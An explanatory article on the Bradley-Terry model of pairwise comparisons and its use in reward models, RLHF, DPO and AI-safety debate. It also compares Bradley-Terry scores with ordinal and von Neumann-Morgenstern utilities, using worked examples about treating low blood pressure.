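# Bradley-Terry scores for actions and arguments: real-valued utilities or a weak ordering

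## Judging actions by the evidence for them

The Bradley-Terry model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one of two items is better or that the two are equal. Given enough comparisons, the model gives each item a real-valued score, and the further one item's score is above another's, the more often the first should win. Chess players' Elo ratings work in much the same way. AI developers use the model to turn people's opinions about a system's behaviour into a signal for training that system. Some researchers also use it to score an action together with the evidence offered for it, so the same medical treatment can score high on some facts about the patient and low on others.

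Scores give the distances between options as well as their order. If three treatments score 5, 4 and 0, the first two are close together and the third is far behind. It isn't clear that anyone needs the distances, or that the people who made the comparisons supplied them, since they only picked the better of each pair. Economists had much the same argument in the first half of the twentieth century about whether a consumer's satisfaction is a quantity or just an order of preference.

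### Why people compare instead of grading

Grades seem better to collect than comparisons. A grade between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison yields a single bit. You can also work out comparisons from grades, but not grades from comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, whom they randomly assigned either to type in numbers or to compare two items. The tasks included estimating people's ages from photographs, estimating distances between cities, and rating advertising taglines. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, or the disagreements in the two tasks with no right answer.

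The people who compared directly did better on all seven tasks. On city distances they got 17% of the comparisons wrong, against 46% for comparisons converted from typed numbers. On counting spelling mistakes the gap was much smaller, 40% against 46%. Comparing directly was also quicker, with a median time of 84 seconds on the distance task against 305 for those who had to type a figure.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first grading each in their heads. Graders also differ in how they use a scale, and the same grader may drift over time. Comparisons avoid both problems. But a comparison provides so little information that it gives better estimates than grades only when people make few enough mistakes in comparing. Shah and colleagues advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

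In a later study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories such as landscapes and figure paintings. The specialists graded 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the grades.

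The specialists had compared paintings only within a category, so their answers gave no way to tell whether a good landscape is as good as a good figure painting, and the units of the resulting scale were arbitrary. To get a common scale, Zhao and colleagues went back to the grades and used the paintings the graders agreed on most as fixed points.

### Judge, reward model and policy

The judge is the person who makes the comparisons, or a model trained to imitate that person. The policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Developers fit the reward model to the judge's comparisons and use its scores to train the policy.

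In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural-network policies to control simulated robots or play Atari games without writing down a formula for good behaviour. They showed the judge two video clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a second network, the reward model, to the answers. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to maximise predicted reward, and the judge compared some of the new policy's clips.

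Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour that would be hard to write a formula for.

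Christiano and colleagues collected judges' feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the policy learned only from the reward model's scores. Most of these scores were therefore for behaviour that nobody had compared, which is one reason to care what the scores mean.

### Debate before a judge

A person can easily judge two clips of a robot but may be unable to judge whether a long piece of analysis is sound. Debate is a proposal for that situation. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides who won. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as it can. The proposal relies on a claim that Irving and colleagues present as empirical,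 that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent does best by being honest, because its opponent will expose anything else. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that each debater can keep zooming in on a flaw in one piece of the other's argument until the disputed point is simple enough for a human to judge directly.

Recent evidence suggests that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew about, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when an AI consultant argued for one answer with no opponent. Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about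 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The choice of judge matters because the verdict can become training data. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge decides whether a stronger model's answer is correct, and that decision is the reward label. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict the human verdict because human time is expensive.

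Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the agents, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to preferring Bali. The judge's preference changes with the facts presented, even though the destinations stay the same.

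An action-evidence pair is an action together with the facts or arguments that someone offers for or against it. "Bali, given that it is warm" and "Bali, given that it is warm and the passport will be late" are different pairs with the same action. The evidence can include disputable claims as well as plain facts. In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI agent defends a statistical assumption by citing published papers, and another agent can dispute whether each paper is correct and whether it supports the assumption.

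### Rankings and numbers

A weak ordering is a ranking that allows ties. The judge must be able to compare any two items, and both preference and indifference must be transitive. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. For example, a race with a dead heat for second place produces a weak ordering of the runners who finish.

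Requiring any two items to be comparable is a strong demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from saying that the two are equally bad. Christiano and colleagues let their judges make this distinction. When a judge called two clips equally good, the data recorded an even split. The researchers left out the answer if she said she was unable to compare them. The reward model still ranks such clips, because it gives each one a real number and any two real numbers are ordered.

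In ordinal utility, only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 100, 2, 1 and 0. In cardinal utility, the differences between scores matter too, as they do with temperature, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The two sets of scores then differ greatly, because only the second puts the top item far above the rest.

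Early economists assumed utility was cardinal because they thought of it as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such an amount accurately, and that social scientists should therefore restrict themselves to ordinal comparisons. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave it a different basis by starting from preferences alone and constructing numbers to fit them, in such a way that the differences between the numbers are meaningful. A reward model's scores are likewise constructed from a judge's comparisons.

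### One patient, two treatments

Suppose a patient has dangerously low blood pressure. A judge compares giving intravenous fluids (F), which raise the pressure by adding to the volume of the blood, with giving a vasopressor (V), a drug that raises it by narrowing the blood vessels. The evidence set e1 contains only the low blood pressure. The evidence set e2 also contains the fact that the patient has fluid in the lungs, which more fluid could make worse. The judge prefers F given e1 and V given e2.

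This is consistent, as it was in the Bali example. In a debate, an agent arguing for F would mention only the blood pressure, and an agent arguing for V would bring up the lungs. But the judge's preferences now concern four action-evidence pairs, (F, e1), (V, e1), (F, e2) and (V, e2), and ranking them could mean two different things.

An ordering for fixed evidence ranks the actions given one evidence set. The judge has supplied two of these, F above V for e1 and V above F for e2. An ordering over all pairs puts the four action-evidence pairs in a single ranking, which the judge's two preferences don't determine. Four items have 75 possible weak orderings, and 13 of them are consistent with both preferences. Two of the 13, from best to worst, are (F, e1), (V, e1), (V, e2), (F, e2) and (V, e2), (F, e2), (F, e1), (V, e1). Both rank the treatments the same way for each evidence set, but the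 second reverses every comparison the first makes between a pair with e1 and a pair with e2.

When actions are compared only with others judged on the same evidence, the comparisons leave the groups unconnected, however many there are, as with the landscapes and figure paintings. The judge could presumably compare actions across groups if asked. A doctor might have an opinion on whether the case for fluids, when all anyone knows is that the blood pressure is low, is stronger than the case for a vasopressor when the lungs are also known to be wet. But she never has to form that opinion to treat a patient.

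A judge model that gives a real number to every pair of action and evidence makes all the pairs comparable, even those the judge never compares. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained such a model, J(a, e) for an action a with evidence e, to judge debates over the treatment of sepsis. The judge in these debates always compares two actions on the same evidence. Yet for actions F and V and evidence e1 and e2, the four numbers J(F, e1), J(V, e1), J(F, e2) and J(V, e2) have some order and definite distances between them. Part of that order comes from the judge's comparisons, and the rest may come from how the model generalises or be arbitrary.

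The judge's opinions can be represented by real numbers whose differences are meaningful across all the pairs, or more modestly by a ranking. Separate rankings, one for each evidence set, may be enough. The choice depends on what the scores are for. A doctor who already has the facts only has to choose between F and V. An advocate who wants the most convincing case for V has to compare (V, e1) with (V, e2). If nobody has examined the lungs yet, the doctor has to weigh the harm of one mistake against the harm of the other. A developer who trains a policy on these scores may add them up over a whole course of treatment, combining slight preferences with strong ones.

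## How the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores

Statisticians write the Bradley-Terry model in two equivalent ways. In the first, each item has a strength, a positive number s, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three comparisons in four. In the second, which reward models use, each item has a score u. The score can be any real number, and the strength is exp(u). The formula becomes

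P(A beats B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. So if three treatments score 5, 4 and 0, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, and the first to the third more than 99% of the time.

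Bradley and Terry thought differences should be measured with the logarithms of the strengths, which they said "occur on a linear scale" (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*).

### Odds multiply along a chain

If the probability of winning is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats B are s_A / s_B, and their logarithm, the log-odds, is u_A − u_B. The odds that A beats C are therefore the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds that A beats C must be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

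Conversely, if odds multiply in this way, the Bradley-Terry model follows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this multiplication rule among the principles from which people have derived the formula, and credits it to I. J. Good in 1955. We can pick any item R as a reference and define every other item's score as its log-odds of beating R. The odds of A beating B are then the odds of A beating R times the odds of R beating B, so the log-odds of A beating B are u_A − u_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

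Good's principle is a stronger version of a more obvious one. If B is more likely to beat C than to beat D, then A should also be more likely to beat C than to beat D. Hamilton and colleagues call multiplying odds perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this, but other formulas do too.

### Chess players, weights and buses

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo was the first to find the model, in a 1929 German paper on chess, later translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). He begins with tournaments in which every player meets every other the same number of times, so organisers can rank the players by counting wins. The strengths his model assigns to players also work when the schedule is uneven and counting wins would be unfair. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), statisticians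 overlooked the paper until the mid-1960s, when the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser drew their attention to it. By then Bradley and Terry had independently worked out the same model.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a closely related model in 1927, to measure things like how heavy a weight feels. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person encounters it. The impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the item's true value, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. Replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The choice makes little practical difference. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then A beats C about 95% of the time in Thurstone's model and 94% in Bradley and Terry's.

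R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, which implies that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Each option's probability is then its strength divided by the total strength of all the options, and with two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the best-known objection, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom gives each of the three a probability of one third, although the commuter presumably still takes the car half the time.

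### One judge's noise or many judges' disagreement

When the model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, the 80% could describe one judge who picks A eight times out of ten, or ten judges of whom eight always pick A and two always pick B. The formula is the same under either assumption.

If the 80% is one judge's noise, she has a definite score for each item but perceives it imperfectly. The model then requires the noise to have the same spread for every item and measures her scores in units of that noise. Suppose two doctors value fluids and a vasopressor identically, but one of them is tired. The alert doctor prefers fluids in 95% of comparisons and the tired one in 73%, so the fitted difference between the treatments is 2.9 for the alert doctor and 1.0 for the tired one.

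If the 80% is disagreement, each judge is consistent and the randomness comes from which judge answers. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out what the Bradley-Terry formula then requires in language-model training. Every response must have a fixed true score, to which each judge adds a personal bias. The difference between a judge's biases towards two responses must follow a logistic distribution across judges, with the same spread for every pair. They point out that the same formula also follows from fixed scores and noisy comparisons.

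Annotators can disagree without being biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that two reasonable annotators may differ and that some will reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting one set of scores to people who disagree amounts to holding an election. Given enough comparisons and a separate score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, and it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which instead ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in those votes.

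On this reading, a large score difference means that many judges agree, and it may be unrelated to how strong their preferences are. If 80% of judges mildly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, A still scores 1.4 points higher.

Asking the same judge about the same pair several times would help to tell noise from disagreement, but reward-model data seldom allow this because, as Sun and colleagues note, each response typically appears in a single comparison. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, cite a result that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what mixture of preferences a population holds. Learning the mixture requires judges to rank three or more responses at a time.

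### Fitting the scores

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so they have to be estimated from the comparison results. Suppose a judge compares three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B eight times, B beats C eight times, and A beats C seven times.

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model would produce exactly these results if the scores were true. It is the product of the probabilities of the thirty comparisons:

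P(A beats B)^8 × P(B beats A)^2 × P(B beats C)^8 × P(C beats B)^2 × P(A beats C)^7 × P(C beats A)^3

If all three scores are equal, every factor is one half and the likelihood is about one in a billion. Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize the likelihood.

The logarithm of the likelihood is easier to work with because it turns the product into a sum. As A's score increases, the log-likelihood rises at a rate of 1 − p for each comparison A won and falls at a rate of p for each one A lost, where p is the model's probability that A wins that comparison. Adding these rates over all of A's comparisons gives A's actual number of wins minus its expected number under the model. This difference must be zero for every item at the maximum, so the fitted scores are those for which each item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

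In the example A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. Since these totals are evenly spaced and each pair met equally often, B's score lies halfway between the other two. Call it 0, and call the others d and −d. A's expected wins must then satisfy

10 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2d)) = 15

The solution is d ≈ 0.76, so the scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
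|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 68% |
| B beats C | 80% | 68% |
| A beats C | 70% | 82% |

The fitted scores predict that A beats B 6.8 times and C 8.2 times, for a total of 15, which matches A's actual number of wins, as it should. But all three predicted percentages are off by about 12 points. No other scores would match all three, because if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 94% of the time, and the judge chose A only 70% of the time. The fitted percentages are therefore too low for the first two pairs and too high for the third. With only ten comparisons per pair, this could easily be due to chance. If the model were true, a mismatch at least this large would occur roughly 13% of the time. With a thousand comparisons per pair and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

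Given how often each pair met, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose instead that A had beaten B ten times out of ten, B had beaten C ten times out of ten, and A and C had split their ten comparisons evenly. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, so the fitted scores would be the same. The model would still give A an 82% chance of beating C, even though the judge had chosen each equally often. Hamilton and colleagues trace this property to work by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber in 1963, who showed that the formula can also be derived from it. A reader who has only the scores can't tell which of the two records produced them, so each pair's win counts have to be kept as well.

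### Solving the equations

With more items there is usually no neat solution, so the fitting proceeds by repeated correction. Zermelo's own method, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, starts with any positive strengths and updates each one by the rule

new s_A = (A's wins) / (sum, over A's opponents, of comparisons with that opponent / (s_A + opponent's strength))

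If all strengths start at 1, the first round in the example gives A a strength of 15 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, B 1 and C 0.5. The second round makes A 1.78 times as strong as B, and the third 1.94 times. The ratio settles at 2.13, whose logarithm is the 0.76 in the fitted scores. In 2023, M. E. J. Newman rearranged the same equations into an update that usually converges much faster. In the example, it reaches a ratio of 2.12 by the third round if each calculation uses the latest strengths.

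Elo ratings come from a cruder version of the procedure. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one. Fang and colleagues describe this as gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, one game at a time.

All these methods require that, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Otherwise, either the fit has no finite solution, as when one item always wins, or the comparisons don't determine the distance between the groups.

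### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Even perfect data determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in the example gives 5.76, 5 and 4.24, and every predicted percentage stays the same. This shift multiplies every strength by the same constant. Statisticians therefore set the zero point by convention, such as making the scores add up to zero or giving one item a score of 0. An item with a zero or negative score is not necessarily worthless or harmful.

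Doubling the scores to 1.52, 0 and −1.52 keeps the order but changes the predictions from 68%, 68% and 82% to 82%, 82% and 95%, which fit the judge's answers much worse. So under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the comparisons determine how far apart the items are, though in units that depend on the amount of noise or disagreement.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so Christiano and colleagues shifted their reward model's outputs to an average of zero before training the policy. They also rescaled the outputs to a constant standard deviation. Rescaling preserved the relative sizes of the differences but discarded the unit, so a difference of 1 in the rewards the policy received no longer meant odds of e (about 2.7) to 1.

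### When a neural network produces the scores

A chess rating belongs to a player who plays many games, but a reward model has to score text or behaviour that nobody has compared before. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model, ranking chatbots and training reward models. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Training data for a reward model often contain only half as many comparisons as responses. Fitting a separate score to each response would not work with such data, because half of the responses would have won their only comparison and the other half would have lost it.

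The solution is to let a network calculate the score from the content. A developer typically starts with a language model and replaces its usual output with a small layer that produces one number. The network reads a prompt and a response, and the number it gives at the last token, the final chunk of text, is the response's score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he has kept updating, gives the training loss for one comparison as

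loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(u_rejected − u_chosen))

This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for a classifier's wrong predictions. The loss is 0.20 if the network gave the chosen response an 82% chance of winning, and 1.71 if it gave it an 18% chance. The losses over all comparisons add up to the negative log-likelihood, so minimising the total loss is the same fitting procedure as before, except that training adjusts the network's parameters instead of the scores directly.

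Because the network uses the same parameters to score every response, training on one comparison changes the scores of many other responses. The expected-wins rule no longer holds for each response separately, and the network may generalise well or badly from its training comparisons. Comparisons are usually between two answers to the same prompt, so they form unconnected groups, as do comparisons of treatments based on different evidence. Fang and colleagues do not consider this an obstacle to learning a shared scoring function.

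### From robots to language models

Christiano and colleagues brought the method into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their reward model gave a number to each moment of a video clip, and the sum of those numbers was the clip's score. They fitted the scores to people's choices with the cross-entropy loss, but changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that a person answered at random, which kept the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. People occasionally slip even when one clip is far better, and the original formula gives such slips a probability near zero.

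OpenAI's InstructGPT popularized the approach for language models in 2022. In the standard pipeline, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it, developers first train the model on good demonstrations. They then train it on the reward model's scores while limiting how far it moves from that starting point.

The formula is still the usual choice. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the formula the default for reward models trained on pairwise data. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the comparisons now come from human annotators, a carefully instructed language model, or both. Some annotators also mark how much better the winner is, but Lambert reports that developers most often reduce this to a winner and a loser.

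Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses Bradley-Terry without a separate reward model, training the policy directly on comparisons. A response's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting one. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the preferred responses tend to win. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO avoids the errors of a separate reward model but still assumes that a single number per response can explain the comparisons.

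Other kinds of training don't rely on that assumption. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. For work that is harder to check, they may ask a language model to grade each response against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains such a grader on marks from several frontier models, using the median mark for each criterion. Lambert says that language models used as judges still tend to do worse than conventional reward models on tests of predicting preferences.

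## When an ordering can be written as numbers, and what the numbers mean

The Bradley-Terry model needs judges who sometimes contradict themselves or each other. If they always give the same answers, the best item never loses and the fit has no finite solution. Their answers may still form a ranking, though, and a simpler way to turn a ranking of finitely many items into numbers is to count how many items each one beats.

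### From a ranking to numbers and back

One ranking of the four action-evidence pairs for the patient with low blood pressure is (F, e1), (V, e1), (V, e2), (F, e2), from best to worst. Scoring each pair by the number of others it beats gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same method works for every weak ordering of a finite set. If A is better than B, then by transitivity A beats everything B beats, and it also beats B, so its score is at least one higher. If A and B tie, they beat the same items and have equal scores.

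In their textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove the result another way. They give the worst item, and any tied with it, a score of 1 and remove them. The worst of what remains gets 2, and so on until nothing is left. Suppose A is best, B and C tie, and D is worst. Counting the items ranked below each one gives scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, while removing the worst gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both sets of numbers represent the ranking, as do 5, −1, −1 and −17, which Osborne and Rubinstein use as an example. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores gives another set that represents the same ranking.

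Conversely, any assignment of real numbers to items produces a weak ordering, because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive. So on a finite set, a weak ordering and an ordinal utility are the same thing. Someone who thinks a judge's opinions form only a weak ordering can still store them as real numbers, but she would object to calculations that give different answers for different sets of numbers representing the same ranking.

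A scores highest whichever numbers we use, so any of them will do for choosing the best item. But comparisons between averages depend on the numbers. Suppose the choice is between getting B for certain and flipping a coin for A or D. With the counts, the coin flip averages 1.5 and B scores 1, so the coin flip looks better. With the second set, both come to 2. With the third, the coin flip averages −6 and B scores −1, so B looks better. The judge's ranking of the four items is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't determine whether the coin flip is better than B.

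### When there are infinitely many items

A reward model may have to score any text that anyone could write, and there are infinitely many of those. Scoring each text by the number of others it beats fails because that number may be infinite. But the possible texts are countable, meaning that they can all be put in a single numbered list, for example by length and then alphabetically within each length.

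Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that every weak ordering of a countable set has a numerical representation. His proof lists the items and assigns each a number in turn. The first item gets 0, and a later item that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Otherwise, the item in position m gets m if it is better than everything before it and −m if it is worse than everything before it. If it falls in between, it gets a fraction between the numbers of the items ranked just above and just below it so far. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers. The distances between the scores depend on the order of the list, which is unrelated to anyone's preferences.

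So a judge's weak ordering of anything a debater could write can always be represented by a real-valued score, although a network may not be able to learn it. On larger sets, some weak orderings have no such score. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks items by one feature and uses a second only to break ties.

A lexicographic ordering of finitely many items can always be written as numbers. Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone choosing a seat in a cinema with 40 rows and 50 columns. She wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. If row 1 is nearest the screen and column 1 is on the left, the seat in row r and column c can score 50r − c + 1. Moving back one row adds 50 points, and moving left across a whole row adds only 49, so a better column never outweighs a better row.

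Suppose a doctor ranks treatments by the patient's chance of survival and uses comfort only to break ties, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. No real-valued score can represent her ranking. If one did, then for each chance of survival x, the most comfortable treatment would score higher than the least comfortable one, leaving an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different values of x couldn't overlap, because a treatment with better survival beats one with worse survival however uncomfortable it is. Each interval would contain a fraction, so every x would have its own fraction. That is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954.

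A weak ordering has a numerical representation if and only if it is order-dense. This means that some countable set of items can serve as markers, so that whenever A is better than B, at least one marker ranks between them or ties with one of them. The whole numbers and fractions are such a set for the real line. The doctor's ranking has no such set, because it would need a separate marker for every possible chance of survival, and there are uncountably many. Fishburn concedes that the condition lacks "a simple, intuitive interpretation".

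Using a vector of real numbers instead of a single number solves the problem. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that such vectors, compared lexicographically, can represent an ordering without any special assumptions about the items. The doctor's vector would be survival followed by comfort.

### Utilities from choices between lotteries

The question about the coin flip between A and D has no answer because the judge ranked only the four items. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's solution was to have her rank gambles, or lotteries, as well. A lottery gives each possible outcome a known probability, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too.

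Suppose the patient could recover fully, recover with lasting kidney damage, or die, and that the doctor ranks the outcomes in that order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that such a ranking can't tell us whether the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. A ranking of lotteries can. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory makes four assumptions about it, usually called axioms:

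1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the judge prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. *Continuity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then for some probability p the judge is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
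4. *Independence.* L is at least as good as M if and only if this remains true after mixing both with the same third lottery N, in the same proportions.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with two identical coins. On heads, the first gives you an apple and the second gives you a banana. On tails, either gives you chocolate. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the first coin, however heavily the coins are weighted towards tails. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the usual argument for this. Suppose the coin has already landed but you haven't seen it. If it shows tails, your choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, you want the apple.

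Independence was nevertheless the axiom that made people sceptical of the theory at first, according to Bowling and colleagues. Continuity also rules out some understandable attitudes, such as that of the doctor who puts survival first and comfort second. Let L be a comfortable recovery, M an uncomfortable one and N death. She prefers L to M, but she prefers M to any lottery between L and N that carries a risk of death. No probability therefore makes her indifferent between the lottery and M.

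If the ranking satisfies all four axioms, each outcome can be given a utility so that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

We can find the utilities by setting full recovery at 1 and death at 0 and asking the doctor what chance of full recovery, with death as the alternative, would be as good as surviving with kidney damage. If she answers 80%, kidney damage has a utility of 0.8. An even chance of full recovery or death has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers kidney damage to that gamble. The numbers for full recovery and death were arbitrary. If we had chosen 100 and −50, kidney damage would have a utility of 70 and her choices would be the same.

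We can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any change other than this, which is called a positive affine transformation, would break the link with expected values. A positive affine transformation never changes the ratio between two differences, so the step from death to kidney damage is always four times as large as the step from kidney damage to full recovery.

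Preferences alone can even show that two differences are equal. Bowling and colleagues start from the equation u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which says that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Moving terms around and dividing by two gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the utility differences u(A) − u(B) and u(C) − u(D) are equal exactly when the judge is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Their cardinal utilities therefore also come from a weak ordering, but one over lotteries, a much larger set than the outcomes themselves.

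Another way to get cardinal utility, without involving risk, is to ask the judge to compare differences directly, for example whether she prefers A to B more strongly than C to D. Caldini's *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (2022) gives axioms for such comparisons and traces an equivalent definition to the economist Ragnar Frisch in 1926. Whether people can answer such questions reliably is an empirical question.

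### Why Bradley-Terry scores are not these utilities

Bradley-Terry scores look more like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities than like a bare ranking, because the differences between scores are meaningful. But those differences don't mean the same thing as differences between utilities.

| Kind of number | What determines it | Changes that make no difference | What a gap between two items means |
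|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility | A ranking of the items | Any increasing function | Which item is better |
| Bradley-Terry score | The probability that each item beats each other item, assuming logistic noise | Adding a constant | The log-odds that one item beats the other |
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility | A ranking of lotteries over the items | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Compared with other gaps, how much risk the judge would accept |

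Bradley-Terry scores allow the fewest changes of the three, but much of that apparent precision comes from the assumption about noise. Assuming Thurstone's normal distribution instead would turn the same percentages into different numbers.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine whether to average strengths or their logarithms, the scores. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 94% of the time. The strengths are then 16, 4 and 1, and the scores are 2.77, 1.39 and 0. A coin flip between A and C has an average score of 1.39, the same as B's score, but an average strength of 8.5, more than twice B's. Strengths and scores predict the same comparisons, so no number of comparisons among A, B and C can show whether the judge would prefer B or the coin flip.

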